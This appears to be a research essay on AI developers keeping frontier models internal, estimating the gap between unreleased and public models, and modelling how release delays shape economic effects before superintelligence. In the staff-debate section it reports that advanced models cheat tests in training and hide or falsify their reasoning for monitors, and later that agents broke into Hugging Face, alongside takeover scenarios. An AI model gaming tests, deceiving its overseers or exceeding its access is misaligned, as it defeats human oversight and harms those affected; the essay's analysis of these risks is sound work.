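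The explanation is plausible, because the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and turning every experiment into a product would be expensive. But staff also had a better research tool that rivals couldn't buy, as we would expect if Anthropic kept the model private for competitive advantage. Comparing Model 2 with Fable 5.1, which went on sale a few weeks later, would help decide between the two explanations. If the models were about equally good, Anthropic gave up little by keeping Model 2 private. If Model 2 was much better and staff kept using it for months, the competitive explanation would look stronger.

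### What the companies have promised

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with weaker, conditional ones.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

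Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now ties delay to the company's lead. Its main promise is that Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and even faster progress seems likely.

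Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If it stops development and its rivals keep going at the same pace, the promise binds it for about three months. After that, it may resume development even if the risk isn't contained.

The promise works against the usual incentive when Anthropic has a long lead, because Anthropic would then benefit most from keeping a highly capable model for research. The promise doesn't apply in a close race, although pressure to cut corners is probably greatest then. Anthropic may also never have clear evidence that it is far enough ahead, since its rivals have unreleased models too.

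Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor with such a model can show that it has strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections and delay its own models until it does. The company also says it may pause in any other situation. The Mythos restriction seems to have been a voluntary decision of this kind, since Anthropic concluded in June that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace.

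According to The Decoder, the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules lets OpenAI change its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk doesn't rise.

After the summer, leaders at both companies argued for slower progress. Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, promised in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This promise concerns development, since scaling means training with more compute. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until the industry has shared safety standards.

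But Pachocki sets no threshold at which OpenAI must stop, so it's hard to imagine evidence that would show it had broken the promise. He also gives defenders' need for powerful, well-behaved AI to protect against other AI as a reason to continue. That argument favours giving defenders access to new models, even if the public has to wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing how quickly AI improves without halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to check that they have. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

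Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is to extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Anthropic commits to only the first step on its own. Giving evaluators access would make a slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't slow development.

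Both men treat competition as the main obstacle to slowing further. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took the same view in a petition asking Washington to support an international way to slow AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because he expected China to keep going, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The staff debate in November

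On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed some of their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Part of the problem is that models rewarded in training for passing tests can learn to cheat, and more capable models cheat better. According to her sources, the most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

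Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, as it had when it delayed training to improve security.

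OpenAI's reply is about release, while Anthropic's also covers training and internal use. If the staff are right that the models are hard to control, Anthropic's point matters more, because ending sales would leave much of the danger in place.

Danger best explains why the staff want to hold models back, since many of them own shares and would profit from higher sales. It explains less well what the companies will do, because by early December neither had announced that it would stop releasing frontier models. The report also doesn't name a model that missed a launch date, so there is no particular delay to explain.

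If either company withholds a model, how it uses the model internally will be a clue to its reason. A company worried about losing control of the model would limit which staff and agents could use it and what they could connect it to, while one seeking an advantage would give it to as many researchers as possible. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could check this from usage records, if the company also let them see its unreleased models.

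## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

Evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could measure how far a company's private models are ahead of its public ones. For now, outsiders have to estimate the gap from what developers write when they release a model, what they achieve with unreleased models, and what their staff tell reporters.

### What outsiders can see

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) quotes several system cards that confirm staff used the model before its release. Anthropic wrote that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI mentioned internal use of an unfinished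 GPT-5.5. These remarks don't show how long staff had the models, since they are consistent with both a few weeks of testing and four months of daily work.

Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, but that is hard to quantify. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer dprkay noticed that two unreleased models on METR's chart of Anthropic's models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the chart's recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Brinton's average gap of five points, from the same chart, comes to about nine weeks.

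Neither figure seems to match the description "far more powerful", though Mills's sources spoke in late November and may have had newer models in mind. The chart also has large error bars. Anthropic says it redacted METR's evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so competition between companies makes the gap harder to measure.

OpenAI has been more open about how well its models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) charts this measure, even though doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The chart includes an unreleased model, which Mowshowitz interprets as a further step beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model (Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)). OpenAI published the chart on 22 November, five days after the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card*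 (2026). If Mowshowitz's interpretation is right, OpenAI had a stronger model within a week of its latest release.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same base. If so, OpenAI was using that base to work on the problem at least ten weeks before customers could use it.

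This is good evidence that a gap existed, but it doesn't show how large the gap was. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent, and hardly any customer could have paid for that. The best public model might also have found the proof with the same resources. Credit for the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

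The gap may also be unusually wide in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easy to train models in both fields with reinforcement learning. An internal model could therefore be far ahead of public ones at proofs but only slightly ahead at writing a business plan. Developers also choose which results to announce, and they have little reason to publicise the problems their internal models failed to solve.

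### From internal use to public release

The table lists the models with a known date, or a latest possible date, for first internal use. It includes GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | First known internal use | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
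| Anthropic's Model 2 | By August 2026 | None planned | Open-ended |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 8 September 2026, if gw's guess is right | 17 November 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's next internal model | By 22 November 2026 | Not by early December | At least 2 weeks |

These dates don't show a trend. All but GPT-4's come from 2026, so they can't show whether delays grew between 2025 and 2026. GPT-4 has the longest completed interval, but the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are minimums, and the actual ones could be months longer. An average would be meaningless because Model 2 may never go on sale. Anthropic routinely trains experimental models like Model 2, so one such model isn't a sign of growing secrecy.

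Writers also choose different start and end points when they measure the gap. Pistillo counts the six months that OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4 for launch as internal availability, but testing a model for safety is different from using it for daily work. The seven months in the table start at the end of training, but staff can start using a model before then, as they did with Opus 4.6. OpenAI may still have been training GPT-6 Astra in early August.

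The end of the interval can be just as unclear. Mythos Preview reached outside partners after six weeks, so the interval is six weeks if a limited release counts. The public waited fifteen weeks and then got Fable 5, a later model with safeguards. Anthropic has never sold Mythos Preview itself to everyone. Only the fifteen-week figure measures how long the public waited for most of the abilities.

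### How a four-month delay can become a twenty-month gap

Even if delays stay the same length, internal models can get further ahead. Let v be the company's current pace of progress compared with its earlier pace, so that v was 1 in the past. If the public gets every model after a delay of d months, the gap at time t is all the progress the company made during the last d months:

gap(t) = ∫ v(s) ds, from s = t − d to s = t

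If the pace is constant, the gap is v × d. At the earlier pace, a four-month delay produces a gap of four months of progress. At five times that pace, the same delay produces a gap of 4 × 5 = 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. The public still waits four months for each model, but the unreleased model is much further ahead of the public one. To keep the gap at four months of earlier progress, the company would have to release each model after about 24 days.

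The gap reaches twenty months only if the company works at the faster pace for the whole delay. If the pace climbs steadily from 1 to 5 over four months, the average is 3 and the gap is twelve months. After a single speed-up, the gap therefore grows for four months and then levels off. If research keeps getting faster, perhaps because each model helps build the next, the gap keeps growing even if the release schedule stays the same.

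Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic, on a smaller scale. Brinton's five-point gap is about nine weeks of progress at the recent pace, which METR found to be roughly twice the earlier one. At the earlier pace, the same five points would have taken Anthropic about four months.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

How much the gap has grown depends on how much progress has sped up, and the largest estimate comes from OpenAI's chart. The chart covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Raschka (2026) explains the chart's score, called loss or log-perplexity, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token and averages the results, so a lower score is better.

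overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Put as probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the mathematical model about 47%.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. This is sensible because OpenAI's chart places models at either their release date or their evaluation date. An unreleased model is plotted without the delay that makes the others appear later, which could make progress look faster than it was.

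The difference in pace matters a lot for forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would typically assign the correct token a probability of about 50%. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one.

But the sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that it ranges from about fourfold to tenfold depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI measured every model on a small set of its own code. It also changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, which may have distorted the comparison. Don't Worry About the Vase relays researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

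The old pace may also have been unusually slow. There was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during much of that time, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, AI's help with research may have had little to do with the fall in loss, which will slow when the backlog runs out.

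Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same objection and gives Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different data.

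According to Techkoll, neither METR's broad capability index nor Epoch AI's has a break matching a sevenfold speedup in early 2026. If useful abilities had sped up that much, the indexes should show it. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so test scores can improve when loss barely changes, and loss can improve when test scores barely change.

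Other measures show smaller speed-ups. Epoch AI found in April that, on three of four measures, models that reason before answering were improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The table applies these estimates to a four-month delay.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier | Gap after a four-month delay, in months of earlier progress |
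|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 2 times (range 1.1 to 2.9) | 8 (4 to 12) |
| Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss | 7 times (range 4 to 10) | 28 (16 to 40) |

Eight months is a better guess than 28 for the abilities a customer would notice, because the first two rows are based on tasks. Eight months is still twice the gap that the same delay used to produce.

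Alternatively, each company may have sped up only once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that now runs into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both speed-ups might have come from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic scaled up later. If so, the capability gap created by a fixed release delay would have doubled once at each company and would now be stable. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, as METR tentatively concluded, the gap is more likely to keep growing.

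### What researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, and asked whether companies would keep such models to themselves. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

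Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The interviewers also asked about models that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier AI. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company, since Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

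Field and colleagues counted the interviews in which each reason came up. The same person could give several, including reasons on both sides.

| Reason | Expected effect | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited compute | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | Internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Public release | 10 |
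| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Public release | 6 |
| Value of specialised uses outside the company | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets will spread anyway | Public release | 3 |

One former employee of a leading AI company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, so a company would gain more by using its model than by selling it. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company said AI companies have a lot to gain from selling because they know far less than their customers about every field except AI.

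The study is better evidence of how researchers reasoned than of how likely each outcome was. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. The sample wasn't random, because ten participants came through personal contacts or referrals and the interviewers looked for people who had thought about automated AI research. One researcher sorted the reasons, and no one else checked the results. Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts, including the split between internal and public release. With only 20 clear answers, moving two people to another group would change the result by ten percentage points.

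The two headline results also don't match well. Seventeen people expected more internal use, but only ten clearly expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. At least seven of the seventeen must have given a mixed, unclear or opposite answer to the narrower question. Some may have expected companies to keep their best model internal and sell a weaker one, which would be consistent with both answers.

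### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling strong coding models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from later that month, presents two cheaper models with many of the same advances in coding. OpenAI thus sold both the large model and the smaller ones, whereas one PhD student in the study had expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only smaller models distilled from it.

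By the study's broad definition, the ten people who expected companies to keep research-capable models internal have been mostly wrong so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff use AI heavily for research, and customers can buy models that do much of the same work. The founder who stressed fundraising seems to have been closer to right. But companies used some of their newest models internally for weeks or months while selling older ones, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 while blocking some requests about frontier AI development, which falls between the two answers.

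The participants' reasons matched events less well. Participants most often cited competitive advantage as the reason for internal use, but developers mostly attributed their delays in 2026 to danger. Seven participants thought the government might stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves. In June the US government did nearly the opposite by forcing Fable 5 off the market and asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

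The ten may still be right about what comes next. Many participants imagined systems that could eventually run AI research with little human help. By METR's tentative figures, AI was still speeding up Anthropic's research less than twofold in the autumn of 2026. At that rate, a short lead over a rival with similar tools doesn't matter much. If a future model makes research ten times as fast, the same lead would matter far more, and companies might start behaving as the ten expected.

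## How delayed release changes when effects arrive

If companies kept their best models for research, customers would get those models later. The effects on the economy might simply come later too, but they could also come more suddenly, or not until someone had built superintelligence.

### From a finished model to a measured effect

A developer finishes a model and releases it, firms build it into their work, and statisticians eventually measure what changed. Suppose the developer releases a model 4 months after finishing it, an accounting firm takes 12 months to reorganise around it, and the statistics come out 3 months after that. The effect shows up 19 months after the model was finished. If the developer waits 18 months to release it, the effect shows up after 33 months.

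Withholding a model directly delays only its release, but it can also change how long adoption takes. A better model may require less reorganisation, so a firm might need 6 months to adopt it instead of 12. But a firm that never used the weaker models in between hasn't learned which tasks to hand over or how to check the results.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects grow, because either can outpace the other. Regulation and safety concerns can keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. But if more advanced AI is also quicker to adopt, effects can grow faster than abilities. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect because of regulation, until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power by force.

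### Three release policies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best model could add 1% to yearly output today if every firm made full use of it, and that this potential gain doubles every six months. It reaches 64% after 36 months, when the company builds superintelligence. Until now, customers have received each model four months after the company finished it.

Suppose also that each month firms close 5% of the gap between what the best public model could add and what AI already adds:

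next month's increase = 5% × (P − E)

where P is the potential of the best public model and E is the effect so far. If P is 5% and E is 1%, AI adds another 0.2 percentage points next month.

The company can keep releasing models with a four-month delay, hold back everything new for 18 months and then return to its old schedule, or let its public version fall a year behind its internal one and keep it there. Internal progress and the adoption rule are the same in all three cases.

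| | Release after four months | Hold for 18 months, then release | Sell a version a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first adds 1% to output | Month 15 | Month 21 | Month 23 |
| Effect in month 18 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Effect in month 24 | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Growth from month 18 to month 24 | 2 times | 4.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Effect in month 36, when superintelligence arrives | 11.7% | 11.3% | 4.7% |
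| Output lost over the three years | None | 1.4% of a year's output | 4.4% of a year's output |

The 18-month hold makes surprisingly little difference by month 36. Most of the potential comes from the newest models, and by then customers have been getting those on the original schedule for a year and a half. Selling a version that is a year behind reduces output by three times as much, even though customers always have something fairly recent.

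The ranking depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived in month 18 instead, the effect would be smallest under the hold, because the company would not yet have released anything new.

Delay also changes how steeply the effect rises. On the day the hold ends, the potential of the best public model jumps from 0.6% to 5%. Output doesn't jump with it, because firms still need time to adopt the model, but the effect goes from growing by less than 0.01 points a month to growing by 0.23.

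Slower adoption makes the release policy less important. If firms close only 1% of the gap each month, the effects at superintelligence are 3.0%, 2.8% and 1.2%. Most of the potential then goes unused even when the company releases promptly.

The example also assumes that no rival sells anything better. If one did, customers would switch to it, and the delay would mostly cost the company sales.

### Later, more abrupt, sooner, or too late

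Withholding can change the timing in four ways, and more than one can happen at once.

If the company releases models as often as before but with a longer delay, the only change is that effects arrive later. After the first few months, the year-behind version in the example produces almost the same curve as prompt release, shifted eight months later. This holds only if withholding doesn't change the pace of research or adoption, and if superintelligence is far enough away for the delayed effects to appear first.

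AI's effects arrive later and more abruptly if the company saves up its progress and releases it all at once, as it does after the 18-month hold. For the rise to be abrupt, firms must also be able to use the new model about as quickly as they would have used a series of smaller improvements. If they have to start learning from scratch, the rise will be more gradual.

Withholding models can eventually make effects arrive sooner if it speeds up research enough to make up for the delay. Suppose the company progresses 1.5 times as fast because it sells only a year-old version. After 28 months, customers have a model that reflects 16 months of faster work, which equals 24 months at the old pace. They would have had the same model by then if the company had kept the old pace and released after a four-month delay. From then on, the year-old version is better than the one they would have had with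 the shorter delay.

But faster research also brings superintelligence forward. If it was 36 months away at the old pace, it now arrives after 24, before customers have caught up. In that case, no speed-up in this model is large enough to help customers before superintelligence arrives. If it was 72 months away, it now arrives after 48, and customers have the better AI model for the last 20 of those months. In both cases, the effects of superintelligence itself also come sooner.

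A factor of 1.5 is probably too high. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute went to customers in the first half of 2026, so moving all the chips that serve customers to research would give research at most about 1.5 times as many chips. Research would speed up by less than that, and the company would still need some chips to serve its year-old model. It would also have less money to buy new chips.

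Finally, superintelligence can come before most ordinary effects. This happens if the release delay plus the time firms need to adopt a model that could transform the economy is longer than the gap between that model and superintelligence. Suppose the gap is 24 months and adoption takes 12. With a 4-month release delay, people live with the transformed economy for 8 months before superintelligence. With an 18-month delay, firms would finish adopting the model 6 months after superintelligence.

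If that time is very short, no release policy helps. *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and its successor is a superintelligence by December. Even if the company had sold Agent-4 from its first day, firms could hardly have reorganised around it in a few weeks.

### Smooth inside the company and sudden outside

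Staff can try each new version of a model during training, while customers see only the versions the company releases. If the internal model improves by two points a month on some index, staff see that steady improvement regardless of the release schedule. Customers see jumps of six points if the company releases every three months, and 36 points if it releases every 18 months.

A long delay alone doesn't cause large jumps. A company could release every model exactly a year late, and customers would still see smooth progress, just a year later. The jumps grow when releases are further apart, when the delay suddenly shrinks, or when research speeds up while the company keeps the same schedule. If progress is ten points a month, releases every three months already produce jumps of 30 points.

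Small improvements in reliability can add to the surprise. Suppose an AI agent has to get ten steps right to finish a job. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about 35% of jobs. At 93%, 96% and 99% per step, it finishes about 48%, 66% and 90%. Staff may have watched each of these improvements, but customers who get only the first and last versions see a tool they couldn't trust become one that can replace much of their work.

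Progress can also be fast without jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down. Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. A company that released nothing for 18 months of that period would hide its progress from the public for about half of the transition.

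*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research. Outsiders would then see the least of the models that drive the fastest progress. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried most often about concentrated power and progress speeding up out of public view.

Outsiders may still get some warning. Some interviewees expected insiders to leak milestones and companies to boast about their results, and rivals may release intermediate models. Customers would be surprised only if the leading companies all held back at about the same time. Even then, published test results could help governments and investors prepare for an unreleased model, though they would be less useful to a firm that has to learn how to use it.

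### Do large economic effects have to come first?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI will transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it probably will. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year (quoted by AI Impacts). Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% today.

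Christiano's main argument is that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one. Developers try to make AI useful, so the slightly worse version should already be worth a lot. If a company could raise money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that transformed the world, and made "6 months of absurd profits".

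The profits depend on someone deploying the earlier AI. A developer might keep it for research instead, but if several companies have similar models, at least one will probably sell its model. Withholding therefore weakens Christiano's argument most when one company is far ahead or all the leading companies do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, replied to the essay in 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until the world ended abruptly. He argued that if people can already design a vaccine in a day, designing it in an hour would hardly help, because approval and bureaucracy take up most of the time. Likewise, an AI that could build houses would still face the laws that stop people from building them.

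Yudkowsky thinks the most dangerous AI will be a research prototype, and expects that "prototypes are much more advanced than whatever is currently commercializable". His view doesn't require companies to withhold anything on purpose, since a company may be eager to sell the prototype but run out of time. He also suggests, though, that developers with an AI too weak to save the world might hide it, because showing it off would attract unwelcome attention.

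He also rejects the idea that an AI with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A nuclear reactor behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 more on average instead of 0.999. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful. He expects AI's impact to take roughly a year to double, not weeks, around the time AI matches human output.

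Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely in one case, where people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day start. But a company that withholds a model from customers while using it internally keeps speeding up research the whole time, so its research has no reason to jump suddenly later. Unused potential builds up in the rest of the economy instead, and the same reasoning predicts a sudden rise there once people get access.

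Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that a steadily growing AI part hardly affects the total until it is large. If everything else grows by 3% a year and the AI part triples every year, output grows 2.2-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which passes Christiano's test. If the AI part quadruples instead, output grows only 1.7-fold in those four years, which fails. Withholding makes failure more likely, because the AI part starts smaller and has a larger gap to close.

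History doesn't rule out such a sharp change. Davidson looks at how many times longer one doubling of world output took than the next. Christiano's test allows a ratio of up to about four, and his best guess was two. Every ratio since 1913 has been below two, but Davidson cites work by AI Impacts that found that a ratio above four was plausible around the start of farming. Davidson guessed that a few ratios would be three or four, with more than a 20% chance of one above eight.

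Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a different reason to expect visible effects first. It estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research. Research jobs also need a wide range of skills. Epoch AI judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist. An AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too, so Epoch AI expects waves of disruptive automation before any explosion in growth.

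An AI that could do most jobs won't do them if its developer doesn't release it. Epoch AI expects developers to release it for profit, but a company that values superintelligence highly enough may forgo that profit. AI research also needs much less laboratory work than medicine. Epoch AI's stronger point is that better ideas can't replace experiments for long. If researchers soon need many more chips, AI will have to spread through the chip industry and its suppliers before research can speed up much further. A company could keep its best model secret during a few months of fast research, but it would need the wider economy to sustain that pace for several years.

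Some economists expect modest effects even if companies sell all the AI they develop. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, who accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest boost to economic growth in the medium term. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links", the tasks that still depend on slowly improving human labour. If AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job instant, the last hour limits output to ten times the old level. On this view, small effects before superintelligence wouldn't mean that companies were hiding anything.

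So far, AI's abilities have advanced well ahead of its economic effects. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter was about $27 billion. Annualized, that is $107 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. In 2021 Christiano guessed that AI revenue would probably be in the trillions by the time things "get crazy". If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore come long before the economic effects he expected, but superintelligence in 2031 might not.

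This fits Yudkowsky's picture of the economy better than Christiano's, though Christiano was right that coding assistants would become very useful first. Withholding models explains little of this, since both companies were selling strong models all year. Most firms hadn't reorganised around the models they could already buy.

### Effects that don't need a release

Some of a model's effects reach people who never use it. OpenAI could publish its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and mathematicians could build on it immediately, without access to the agents that found it. Mathematical results are unusually quick to put to use. If an unreleased model designed a drug, patients would still have to wait for trials and factories, so keeping the model secret might delay the drug very little.

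Security patches spread even less visibly. When Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix holes in widely used software, anyone who installed the updates became safer, so a few dozen organisations with access could protect millions of people without it. Harm can also reach people without access, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of those agents was running on a model that had never been on sale.

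Investment can come before release because investors act on the profits they expect. A company with a promising internal model may order a data centre years before it sells anything like that model. The builders, electricians and chipmakers get paid in the meantime, and other customers may face higher prices for chips and power. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected trillions of dollars of AI investment before takeoff, largely in the hope of future profit.

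Dean forecast in 2025 that worldwide spending on AI data centres would rise from $600 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. The extra $400 billion is about a third of a percent of world output, so if none of it replaced other investment, it would add about that much to world growth in 2027, whether or not customers ever used the new chips. Dean also expected the data centres to need 62 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027, up from 29 a year earlier.

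Construction could therefore make AI's economic effects visible even if every developer stopped releasing new models. The boom would depend on continued investment, though, and lenders who saw no new products might ask for their money back before superintelligence arrived. Construction also gives ordinary firms no experience with the models, so it does little to prepare them for a sudden release.

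### What revenue, usage and job figures can show

Revenue measures what customers pay for the models they can buy. Two companies that sell equally good models at the same price could have identical sales even if one has an internal model a month ahead of its public one and the other has one a year ahead. Sales also depend on competitors, prices and the number of chips available. OpenAI's sales stayed flat through October and November 2026, even though it released GPT-6.2 Astra during those months and probably had a stronger model in-house.

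Revenue growth might not change noticeably during an intelligence explosion. Dean forecast that the leading company's revenue would roughly triple each year through 2027, reaching an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was at about that level in late November, and Anthropic was above it. In the scenario behind the forecast, the company goes from ordinary AI to superintelligence in 2027, while its revenue keeps tripling annually, much as before.

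Usage figures have the same weakness when they count customers. If customers send twice as many requests, the public model may have improved or become cheaper. Figures for the developer's own staff are more useful because staff can use unreleased models. OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose steeply in 2026, which suggests that they found it increasingly helpful, but the rise doesn't show how much of that help came from models customers couldn't buy.

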